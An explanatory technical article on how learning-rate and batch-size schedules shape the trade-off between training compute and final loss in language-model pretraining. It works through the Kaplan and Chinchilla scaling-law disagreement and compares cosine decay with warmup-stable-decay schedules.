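# How training schedules affect the trade-off between compute and final model performance

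## Training compute, final loss and what a schedule can change

A training schedule is a plan for changing a neural network's training settings during training. Engineers most often schedule the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network's weights. They also schedule the amount of data used for each update and, less often, the size of the network. Two runs with the same network, data and amount of computation can end at different performance because their schedules differ. Most of the evidence comes from the pretraining of language models, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict raw text. In pretraining, a one percent difference in final error can correspond to about a fifth of the computation, even though the two runs' error curves look almost identical on a plot.

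### A training run and its arithmetic

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, also called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. If the model assigned probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers report the average loss over text held out of training, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e^2.5, or about 12, equally likely tokens. Lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can fully predict how a text will continue.

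Training consists of repeated updates to the model's weights. Each update runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss, and then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved. The update then moves every weight a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate η scales the step. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient for each weight and average it over recent updates, but η still scales the step. The batch size B is the number of tokens used in one update, so after S updates the model has trained on D = B × S tokens. Because a batch is a sample of the text, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text, and larger batches reduce the noise.

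The cost of all this follows a simple rule, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived by counting operations. On the way from input to prediction, each of the N weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, costs about twice as much. That gives 6N per token and, for the whole run, a training compute of

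C ≈ 6ND

in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The rule leaves out the part of the attention mechanism whose cost grows with the length of the text in view, which is small unless the text is very long compared with the width of the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that produced the model Chinchilla, checked the rule against a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

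A small training run in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 4.9 billion tokens. The run had 10,000 updates, each on a batch of 480 passages of 1,024 tokens. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

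The learning rate does not appear in 6ND, so changing only the learning-rate schedule can lower the final loss without adding to the training compute C. A batch-size schedule also leaves C unchanged as long as the total number of tokens stays the same. If a schedule enlarges the model partway through the run, N changes, and the compute becomes a sum over the phases, 6(N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + …).

### Why the learning rate falls at the end

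A high learning rate moves the weights farther with each update, which helps while they are far from a good setting. But gradients are noisy, so near a minimum of the loss, each step overshoots by a random amount and the weights jitter around the minimum instead of settling into it.

Liu and colleagues worked this out exactly for a toy loss with two directions. Across the landscape, in the direction x, the loss is a steep parabola, ½kx²; along it, in the direction y, the loss slopes gently down. With gradient noise of standard deviation σ, one update turns x into x − η(kx + σξ), where ξ is a fresh random number of variance 1. After a while the variance v of x stops changing, so it must satisfy

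v = (1 − ηk)²v + η²σ²,

which for small ηk gives v ≈ ησ²/(2k). The average extra loss from the jitter is then ½kv = ησ²/4. The steepness k has dropped out, and the extra loss is simply proportional to the learning rate: halve η and half the noise goes. But progress in the gentle direction y is proportional to η as well, so half the speed goes with it. Hence the usual compromise of a high rate for most of the run and a low one at the end, when little distance is left to give up.

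Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) had proposed this picture for real language models in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, calling it a river valley. The river follows the gentle slope of the valley floor, and the weights bounce between the hillsides as they drift downstream. This explains why runs that hold the learning rate constant and then lower it quickly in a final cooldown have a higher loss than runs with a gradual decay for most of training, but then improve sharply and often end with a lower loss. The sharp drop occurs mainly because the bouncing dies down, revealing progress the run had already made, though the weights also move somewhat further downstream during the cooldown.

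Wen and colleagues call the river valley a conjecture, and a two-dimensional sketch of a space with millions of dimensions should be treated with some caution. They tested it by measuring the loss along the straight line between pairs of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The loss fell and then rose between checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley, but it fell steadily between checkpoints from the cooldown. Later theory, such as *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), still starts from this picture.

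The proportionality also appears in a real model. In their GPT-2 experiment, Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate for 2,000 updates, held it at 6 × 10⁻⁴ for 7,000, and then lowered it over the last 1,000 to a final value, η_final, that varied between runs. For the larger values of η_final, the final loss followed a straight line, 3.145 + 110η_final. By this fit, noise adds 0.066 to the loss of a run that ends at the full rate and 0.022 to the loss of one that ends at a third of it. The fit fails at very small final rates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, not at zero, because the learning rate controls both the size of the jitter and how fast it dies away. If the rate falls too fast, the weights stop moving before they have settled.

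### The compute-performance frontier

To judge a schedule one needs to know what the same compute would have bought without it. Suppose researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and keep only the lowest loss at each amount of compute. These best results form the compute-performance frontier of that way of training, and over wide ranges a curve of the following form fits them well:

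L(C) = E + aC^(−γ).

Here E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The other term is the reducible loss. Its size depends on a, and γ sets how fast it shrinks.

The curve follows from a more detailed formula. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where the second term reflects the limited model size N and the third reflects the limited amount of training data D. Minimizing this sum for a fixed compute C = 6ND shows that N should grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). The published values are E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give γ ≈ 0.154. At this exponent, doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss, so a run at 2.500 would improve to about 2.418.

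A new schedule can have four effects relative to this curve. The first is to move a run along it. If training continues for twice as long, with the model size and schedule adjusted to suit, the loss falls because compute has increased, while the frontier stays the same. Choosing another point on the curve is legitimate, but it does not improve efficiency.

A schedule can also shift the frontier by a constant factor, so that reaching any given loss takes, say, 1.23 times less compute at every scale. In the formula, this replaces C with 1.23C, which is equivalent to lowering a by about 3%. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss before and after the change forms two parallel lines. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of gain the more common in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Their example is switching the optimizer from AdamW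 to Muon, which earlier work had found to be worth about 40% in compute across scales.

A change of slope, meaning a larger γ, is rarer and more valuable because the advantage then grows with scale. If both curves have the same E, the saving grows as C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new). Raising γ from 0.154 to 0.160 therefore increases the saving by about 9% with every tenfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues report such a change for models that they deepened during training. These models matched a standard model with 1.55 times less compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹, and extrapolating the fitted curves gives 2.7 times less at 10²⁵. An advantage can also shrink with scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a benchmark of 11 optimizers, the advantage of even the best ones over AdamW shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

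Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the remaining constant, the limit E, as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would be left even for a perfect model. No schedule could change that entropy, but a fitted E may include more than entropy. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that all the fitted constants hold only for one architecture, one data distribution and one training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule. The toy model above shows how a schedule could affect the limit. If the learning rate never comes down, the jitter never dies away, and the loss approaches a floor above E by an amount proportional to η, however long the run lasts. In reinforcement learning, where performance often levels off at a ceiling, the limit can matter more than any other feature of the curve.

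It is hard to tell from one pair of runs which of the four has happened, because all four can produce the same gap. The frontier consists of the best results that the old recipe can give, so if the old schedule was badly tuned, part of an apparent shift is improvement that tuning the old recipe would also have produced. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* traces many of the speedups claimed for new optimizers to badly tuned baselines.

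### From a difference in loss to a compute multiplier

Researchers compare two training recipes in two ways. They can train with the same compute on both and compare the final losses, which measures the vertical distance between the recipes' curves of loss against compute. This needs only two runs and no fitted formula, but a loss difference such as 0.025 is hard to interpret on its own. They can also compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss, which measures the horizontal distance. The old recipe's compute divided by the new recipe's is called the compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain.

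Losses used to compare recipes should come from finished runs. A loss measured mid-training, while the learning rate is still high, includes noise that the rest of the schedule would have removed, and a recipe that is behind at that point may well finish ahead.

The multiplier follows from the frontier in two lines. Let the old recipe reach L_old and the new one L_new, both with compute C. By the old recipe's frontier, C = (a/(L_old − E))^(1/γ). To get down to L_new, the old recipe would need (a/(L_new − E))^(1/γ). Dividing the second by the first cancels a:

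m = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/γ).

With the Chinchilla constants, if a new schedule lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.475, the reducible loss falls from 0.810 to 0.785, a ratio of 1.0318. Raising this ratio to the power 1/0.154, or about 6.5, gives 1.23. The old schedule would therefore have needed 23% more compute to match the new loss. The new schedule reaches the old loss with about 18% less compute (1 − 1/1.23), provided the gain is the same at that smaller scale.

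Because the exponent 1/γ is large, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, used the same formula to express the harm from repeated documents in the training text as wasted compute. They found that losses 2 to 4% higher were equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute. The exponent also magnifies errors in the loss. Identical runs vary in final loss by about 0.1%, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). At a loss of 2.5, that variation is 0.0025, or 2% in compute by the Chinchilla constants, so the gain of 23% is much larger than the variation between runs, while a claimed gain of 3% would be only slightly larger.

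The dependence on E and γ is more worrying, because nobody observes them directly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted 240 of the original data points, which they read off a published figure, and got E = 1.817 and exponents that give γ = 0.178. The table applies both sets of constants, and the two pairs that take E from one set and γ from the other, to a drop of 0.025 at two levels of loss.

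| Constants | E | γ | m for 2.500 → 2.475 | m for 2.000 → 1.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 1.23 | 1.73 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.178 | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| Old E, new γ | 1.69 | 0.178 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| New E, old γ | 1.817 | 0.154 | 1.27 | 2.60 |

At a loss of 2.500 the two fits agree, but partly by luck. A higher floor raises the amount of extra compute equivalent to a given drop in loss, a steeper curve lowers it, and here the two effects cancel. They no longer cancel at 2.000, where so little reducible loss is left that the position of the floor dominates. There, the same 0.025 drop is equivalent to 73% more compute under one fit and 128% more under the other. A multiplier is therefore hard to use without E, γ and the loss at which it applies. The constants also don't carry over to other data or to models that tokenize text differently,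 since both change what a loss of 2.5 means.

One can avoid the formula by training the old recipe at several budgets and interpolating between the results. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* does this with straight lines on logarithmic axes, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also draws straight lines between neighbouring budgets. This is safer as long as the target loss lies between two losses that the old recipe reached. Beyond the last run, any method has to extrapolate, and the uncertainty can be very large. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for curves that fit the data at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates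 of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit. But on synthetic data, the estimates from two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. A curve with a lower floor and a shallower slope can pass through the same points as one with a higher floor and a steeper slope, so a claim to have changed the slope also needs runs over a wide range of scales.

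### FLOP, steps, hours and money

So far, FLOP has been the only measure of the resources used in training. Training also takes time and money, and a schedule can reduce one of these while increasing another.

The number of updates limits how quickly a run can finish, because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. More chips can share the work of one batch, but they cannot begin the next update early. Doubling the batch size while keeping the total number of tokens fixed halves the number of updates and leaves 6ND unchanged, so with twice the chips the run might take half the time. This requires little extra compute up to the critical batch size. Beyond that size, the extra tokens in each batch improve the update less and less, so the run needs more tokens, and hence more FLOP, to reach the same loss. A laboratory may accept the extra compute to finish sooner. The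 research group Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, and on past trends it expected frontier runs to reach that length by around 2027.

Epoch AI converts a training run's FLOP into a dollar cost by dividing the FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the price of a chip-hour. The number performed in an hour is the chip's peak speed times its utilization, which is the share of the peak that the run achieves. With Epoch's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assuming 40% utilization and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of Chinchilla's size takes about 413,000 chip-hours and costs about $830,000. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so the same budget buys very different amounts of compute in different years.

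None of these measures is good enough by itself. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a re-examination of efficient training methods, identifies problems with each. Updates take different amounts of time under different methods. FLOP counts ignore memory access, communication between chips and how well the work can run in parallel. Wall-clock time varies even on the same machine because of background processes and changes in clock rate. The paper proposes measuring the time per update once on a reference machine and multiplying it by the number of updates.

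A schedule that saves FLOP can still cost more money. Suppose the schedule in the worked example, with its multiplier of 1.23, achieved its gain by varying the batch size or the model size in a way that kept the chips less busy, and utilization fell from 40% to 30%. Reaching the old loss would take 18% fewer operations, but each operation would cost a third more, so the bill would be about 9% higher.

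## The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

A laboratory with a fixed amount of training compute C has to split it between a larger model and more text. Because C ≈ 6ND, doubling the number of parameters N means halving the number of tokens D. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this split in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published a very different one in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule of the earlier experiments. The schedule had raised the measured losses, as they said, but later tests showed that the missing learning-rate decay explained little of the difference between the two rules.

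Both groups described the best model size as a power of compute, N* ∝ C^a, but they disagreed about the exponent a. Since compute fixes the product of model size and number of tokens, the best number of tokens must grow as C^(1−a).

### How Kaplan and colleagues measured their frontier

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By default, they trained models of every size for 250,000 updates on batches of 524,288 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens in all, with the same learning rate schedule. The learning rate rose for the first 3,000 updates (the warmup) and then fell to zero along a cosine. Because they recorded the loss throughout, each run gave them a loss for every amount of compute up to its total. They could then find the model size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute.

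In the raw data, the best model size grew as C^0.88, where C is training compute. Kaplan and colleagues used a fixed batch size B that was inefficiently large for short runs, so they estimated the compute each run would have needed with a very small batch by dividing C by 1 + B/B_crit, where B_crit is the critical batch size at that run's loss. After this correction, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. On this fit, nearly all additional compute should go into larger models, and training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

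Kaplan et al. also compared many schedules on a model with 3 million parameters. They called the choice "mostly irrelevant", provided that the learning rates summed to a large enough total and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay to near zero. The differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.05 in loss. But this test compared finished runs, while the frontier came mostly from unfinished runs that had not yet gone through the final decay.

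Under Kaplan's exponents, a model trained with 100 times more compute should have 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times the parameters and use 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both exponents are about 0.5, so parameters and tokens should each increase 10 times. For a starting model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, Kaplan's rule gives 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens, or 2.4 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's rule gives 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which is still 20 tokens per parameter. The large models of the time were closer to Kaplan's rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

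### A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run

Leaving out the warmup, a cosine schedule that falls to zero over a horizon T sets the learning rate at time t to

η(t) = ½η_max(1 + cos(πt/T)).

This curve is nearly flat at first. The learning rate is still at 98% of its peak after a tenth of the horizon and 90% after a fifth, and it reaches half only at the midpoint. A model saved after 13 billion tokens of a 131-billion-token run has therefore had almost no decay. If the same model is trained in a run planned for 13 billion tokens, it sees the same amount of text for the same compute, but its learning rate decays fully. This removes most of the extra loss from jitter that a high learning rate causes, which the first model still has. The first model's loss is therefore usually an overestimate of the lowest loss achievable with 13 billion tokens.

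Hoffmann and colleagues tested cosine horizons 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the training run, for two run lengths. Their schedules lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over the horizon. By the cosine formula, a run ends at 19% of the peak rate if the horizon is 1.25 times the run length, 55% if it is twice as long, and 91% if it is five times as long. Performance was clearly worse when the horizon exceeded the run length by more than 25%.

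From this they argued that Kaplan's exponent was too high. They give the argument only briefly, and the rest of this paragraph fills it in. The overestimate of the loss is large for checkpoints far short of 131 billion tokens and vanishes near the end of the run. At a small budget, a big model trains on fewer tokens than a small one, so its learning rate has decayed less and its loss looks worse than it should. The estimated best size is therefore too low at small budgets, but about right at large budgets, where the competing runs are nearly finished. A line fitted through these estimates is therefore too steep.

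The Chinchilla paper mentions a second difference between the studies, the size of their models. Most of its models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. The frontier bends slightly, so small models give a somewhat different slope from large ones.

The schedule argument is incomplete, though, because the experiment with mismatched horizons shows only that an unfinished run has a higher loss, not that the best model size changes. If the loss of every model at a given budget is overestimated by the same amount, the curve of loss against model size moves up, but its lowest point stays at the same model size. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that decaying the learning rate to zero tended to give "a fixed improvement" near the end of training.

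### Three estimates of the Chinchilla exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways.

First, they used whole training curves, as Kaplan had, but trained each model size four times, with horizons spanning a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss, and found a = 0.50. These lowest-loss points all lay in the last 15% of their runs, because earlier in a run, its loss was higher than that of some run with a shorter horizon at the same compute.

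The second method used only final losses. For each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, they trained models of many sizes, setting the number of tokens and the cosine horizon so that every run ended exactly at the budget. Plotting final loss against model size at equal compute gives a U-shaped curve called an isoFLOP profile, because models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large are trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each profile, took the model size at its minimum, and traced how that size changed as the budget grew, which gave a = 0.49.

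The third method fitted the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses at once. It gave a = 0.46, and the small difference from the other methods' exponents has a large effect over several orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that at Chinchilla's scale this fit gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods give about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

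Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how the equation was fitted. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made their fitting routine stop before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also explains a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication added a further error, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The refit gives a = 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, and about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a survey of fitting methods, reports that published studies disagree on the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, among other questions, and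 that the choice of equation, training setup and optimization method can each affect the answer.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two rules against each other. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and about 2.8 billion under theirs. They trained the larger model on roughly 35 billion tokens and the smaller on roughly 60 billion, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. They also trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

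The refitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the old split wasted. It predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. A model with the best split could reach 2.000 with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and Gopher used 5.0 × 10²³, so the old split wasted about half of Gopher's compute. This estimate isolates the effect of the split better than the exam scores, which also reflect Chinchilla's newer optimizer and slightly different mix of text. But it relies on a formula fitted to smaller runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two models to compare at that scale.

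This is good evidence that Kaplan's exponent was too high for planning large models. It does little to explain why, because the two studies differed in several ways at once.

### Testing the explanations one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, set out to reproduce Kaplan's result and then remove its differences from Chinchilla step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, in over 900 runs. With Kaplan's batch size, warmup, 131-billion-token cosine schedule and way of counting parameters, they got exponents of 0.864 and 0.835, close to Kaplan's uncorrected 0.88. The table shows the results of the later steps. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last returns to a learning rate with no decay.

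| Setup | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, constant rate | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both the parameter count (N) and the compute (C). The layer holds 4.8 of the 5.2 million parameters in the smallest model here, so leaving it out shrinks both N and C about 16-fold for that model, but by only 8% for the largest. On logarithmic axes, the points for small models move left and down by equal distances, which brings the slope of the line closer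 to 1. Counting the layer lowered the exponent to about 0.70.

The warmup was too long for small models. Kaplan's 3,000 updates took 1.57 billion tokens, but the smallest budget in this study can train a model with 5 million parameters on only 0.4 billion. At small budgets, many runs would have ended while the learning rate was still rising, so it was better to train a smaller model that got further through the warmup. This inflated the best number of tokens at the low end. Once budgets were large enough to get past the warmup, the best number of tokens grew little, and most of the extra compute went into larger models. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warmup of one token per parameter, and the exponent fell to 0.60.

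Porian and colleagues next tested the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured. For every compute budget, they trained seven model sizes with separate cosine schedules, each lowering the learning rate to 1% of its peak by the end of the budget. The exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. The bias that Hoffmann and colleagues described requires the learning rate to have decayed much more for some checkpoints than for others, but under the original 131-billion-token cosine it had barely decayed for any of the competing checkpoints. The best run in this range of compute never used more than 10 billion tokens, by which point that cosine has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%.

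The rest of the gap came from the optimizer's settings. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues searched for better settings on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. The smallest model used batches of 20 passages and a learning rate of 0.013, and the largest used 640 passages and 0.0024. Small batches also needed a higher value of β₂, the AdamW setting that controls how long the optimizer averages squared gradients, because their gradients are noisier. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.497. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, the fit predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

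The batch-size correction lowered Kaplan's exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they combined their tuned settings with Kaplan's warmup and way of counting parameters. So the correction worked reasonably well, and most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.5 comes from the uncounted output layer and the long warmup.

The learning-rate schedule distorted the result through its fixed warmup, which accounts for about 0.1 of the exponent, rather than through its decay. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore partly right if read as blaming the whole schedule. But their experiment varied only the decay, and Porian and colleagues note that later papers also took them to mean the decay.

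This study's main experiments stop at about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the largest budget in Hoffmann's isoFLOP profiles. The tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour models trained at that ratio, though Porian and colleagues argue from their tuning data that the effect is small. The size of each step in the table may also depend on the order in which the corrections were applied. Still, they report that Pearce and Song, working independently on models of up to 5 million parameters, also found that the output layer was a cause of the discrepancy and that Hoffmann's exponent can be reproduced without a decaying learning rate.

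*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, attributing Kaplan's preference for large models to the use of early, unconverged training curves. Its account does not mention the output layer or the warmup. The paper also notes that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss only for a given training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one for much longer, because it is cheaper to run.

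### What the decay does change

Learning rate decay barely changed the best model size, but it clearly lowered the loss. Porian and colleagues compared the lowest loss at each compute budget across their setups. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered this loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but by very little at the largest. The benefit of decay grew with compute, and the loss also seemed to fall faster as compute increased. These results suggest that matching the decay to the run improves the trade-off between compute and performance without much changing the best split between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann's advice to choose the length of the run first and then set the cosine schedule to end with it therefore still holds.

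Unfinished runs can still help with some predictions. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes research in which scaling laws were more reliable when they included intermediate checkpoints, not just final losses, after the researchers discarded data from the first 10 billion tokens of training. They also found that training a large model on about 30% of its data could be enough to extrapolate its final loss. A bias that is similar across a family of models does not necessarily make such a forecast inaccurate, but it always matters when someone treats a checkpoint's loss as final.

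Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, offer a way to separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of more training. Take a short run and a long one, each with its own cosine schedule, and save the long run's weights at the point where it has processed as many tokens as the short run does in total. Then

L_long,end − L_short,end = (L_long,mid − L_short,end) + (L_long,end − L_long,mid).

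The first bracket is the difference in loss between two models that have seen the same amount of text under different schedules. The second is the change in loss over the rest of the longer run. The identity is exact because the mid-run loss cancels.

In the example, a model with about 50 million parameters was trained on a mixture that was 80% mathematics and code, and all the mathematics and code came from a pool of only 100 million tokens. The short run went through this pool 8 times, over 1 billion tokens in total, and the long run 16 times, over 2 billion. At the matched point, the long run's loss on held-out text of the same kind was already 0.034 lower than the short run's. It lost 0.027 of that lead by continuing, and so finished only 0.007 lower. The final losses alone would wrongly suggest that the extra training had done almost nothing.

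The sign of the first term is surprising, because Hoffmann's experiment suggests that the half-finished run should be behind the finished one, and here it was ahead. Repetition of the data can't be the whole explanation, because the half-finished run was ahead by even more, 0.193, on ordinary web text, which made up the other 20% of the mixture. More likely, the short run had too little time at a high learning rate. It made only about 1,900 updates, with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of what Porian and colleagues used at first with batches of the same size. In the river-valley picture, the weights still had far to go downstream, so lowering the rate early lost more from slower progress than it gained from less jitter. The half-finished run's lead also shrank as the runs got longer. Between 16 and 32 passes through the pool, it had vanished on the mathematics and code and was down to 0.087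 on web text.

Kaplan and colleagues had noted a related caveat. They wrote that a short run may tolerate a higher learning rate than a long one, and that they had not tried higher rates for runs that stopped early. A fair comparison of run lengths therefore needs a suitable peak rate for each length, as well as a learning-rate decay that ends when the run does.

Matching the learning-rate decay to every training length takes more compute because each length needs its own run. Porian and colleagues used 2.99 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each set of experiments with matched cosine schedules and 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each set with a fixed schedule, where one run per model size provided the losses for every compute budget.

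## Cosine decay against a constant rate with a cooldown

The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short cooldown. Models trained for different lengths can then share most of their training, instead of each needing a separate cosine run. WSD roughly matches the usual cosine schedule in final loss. A linear decay to zero over a length fixed in advance seems to do better than either, at least in small and medium-sized models trained on plenty of text.

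### The formulas and what they require in advance

Let t be the number of updates so far, W the length of the warmup, T the horizon and η_max the peak learning rate. All three schedules begin with the same warmup, in which the rate rises linearly from zero to η_max. A cosine schedule with a final rate of η_min then follows

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W))).

Most language models trained this way end at a tenth of the peak rate. Linear decay to zero is simpler:

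η(t) = η_max(T − t)/(T − W).

WSD has a constant phase and a cooldown of M updates:

η(t) = η_max for W < t ≤ T − M,
η(t) = η_max f(u) for T − M < t ≤ T, where u = (t − T + M)/M.

Here u is the fraction of the cooldown completed, and f falls from 1 to 0. A linear cooldown has f(u) = 1 − u. Another popular shape, f(u) = 1 − √u, falls faster at first. A quarter of the way through the cooldown, the rate is at 50% of its peak, compared with 75% for a linear cooldown.

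Cosine and linear decay depend on the run length T as soon as the warmup ends, so the trainer has to choose T by then. Under WSD, T doesn't affect the rate until the cooldown starts, so the trainer can decide late in the run when to stop, as long as enough compute remains for the cooldown. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the constant phase of a large run often lasts weeks or months. This makes the flexibility valuable, but it also means that a badly chosen constant rate can waste a lot of compute.

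Extending a finished cosine run is harder. The rate has fallen too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss spike. Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens under either cosine or WSD, then continued from each for another 50 billion tokens under both schedules. The models that started with WSD finished with a lower loss, whichever schedule came second. Two cosine cycles ended with a loss about 0.04 higher than two WSD cycles. The jump in the rate can't fully explain the difference, because the WSD models went through one too. Wen and colleagues suspect that a long time at low rates leaves the weights in a worse place for further training.

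### One trunk, many finished models

With WSD, several finished models can share one constant phase. To get each model, the trainer copies the weights and optimizer state, runs a cooldown on the copy, and lets the original run continue at the constant rate. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that did this whenever it needed a finished checkpoint.

Suppose the horizons are T₁ < T₂ < … < T_K, and each cooldown takes a fraction c of its horizon. The trunk only has to reach the start of the last cooldown, at (1 − c)T_K, so the total number of updates is

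(1 − c)T_K + c(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_K).

Separate cosine runs would take T₁ + T₂ + … + T_K.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters to horizons of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens takes 310 billion tokens, or 1.86 × 10²¹ FLOP, with a separate cosine run for each horizon. With a constant rate and 20% cooldowns, the shared trunk takes 128 billion tokens and the cooldowns take 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion. The total is 190 billion tokens, or 1.14 × 10²¹ FLOP, a saving of 39%. With evenly spaced horizons of 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160 billion tokens, the total falls from 480 to 224 billion, a saving of 53%. When each horizon is double the last, the saving can't exceed 40% with cooldowns of this length, because the longest run accounts for more than half of the cosine total.

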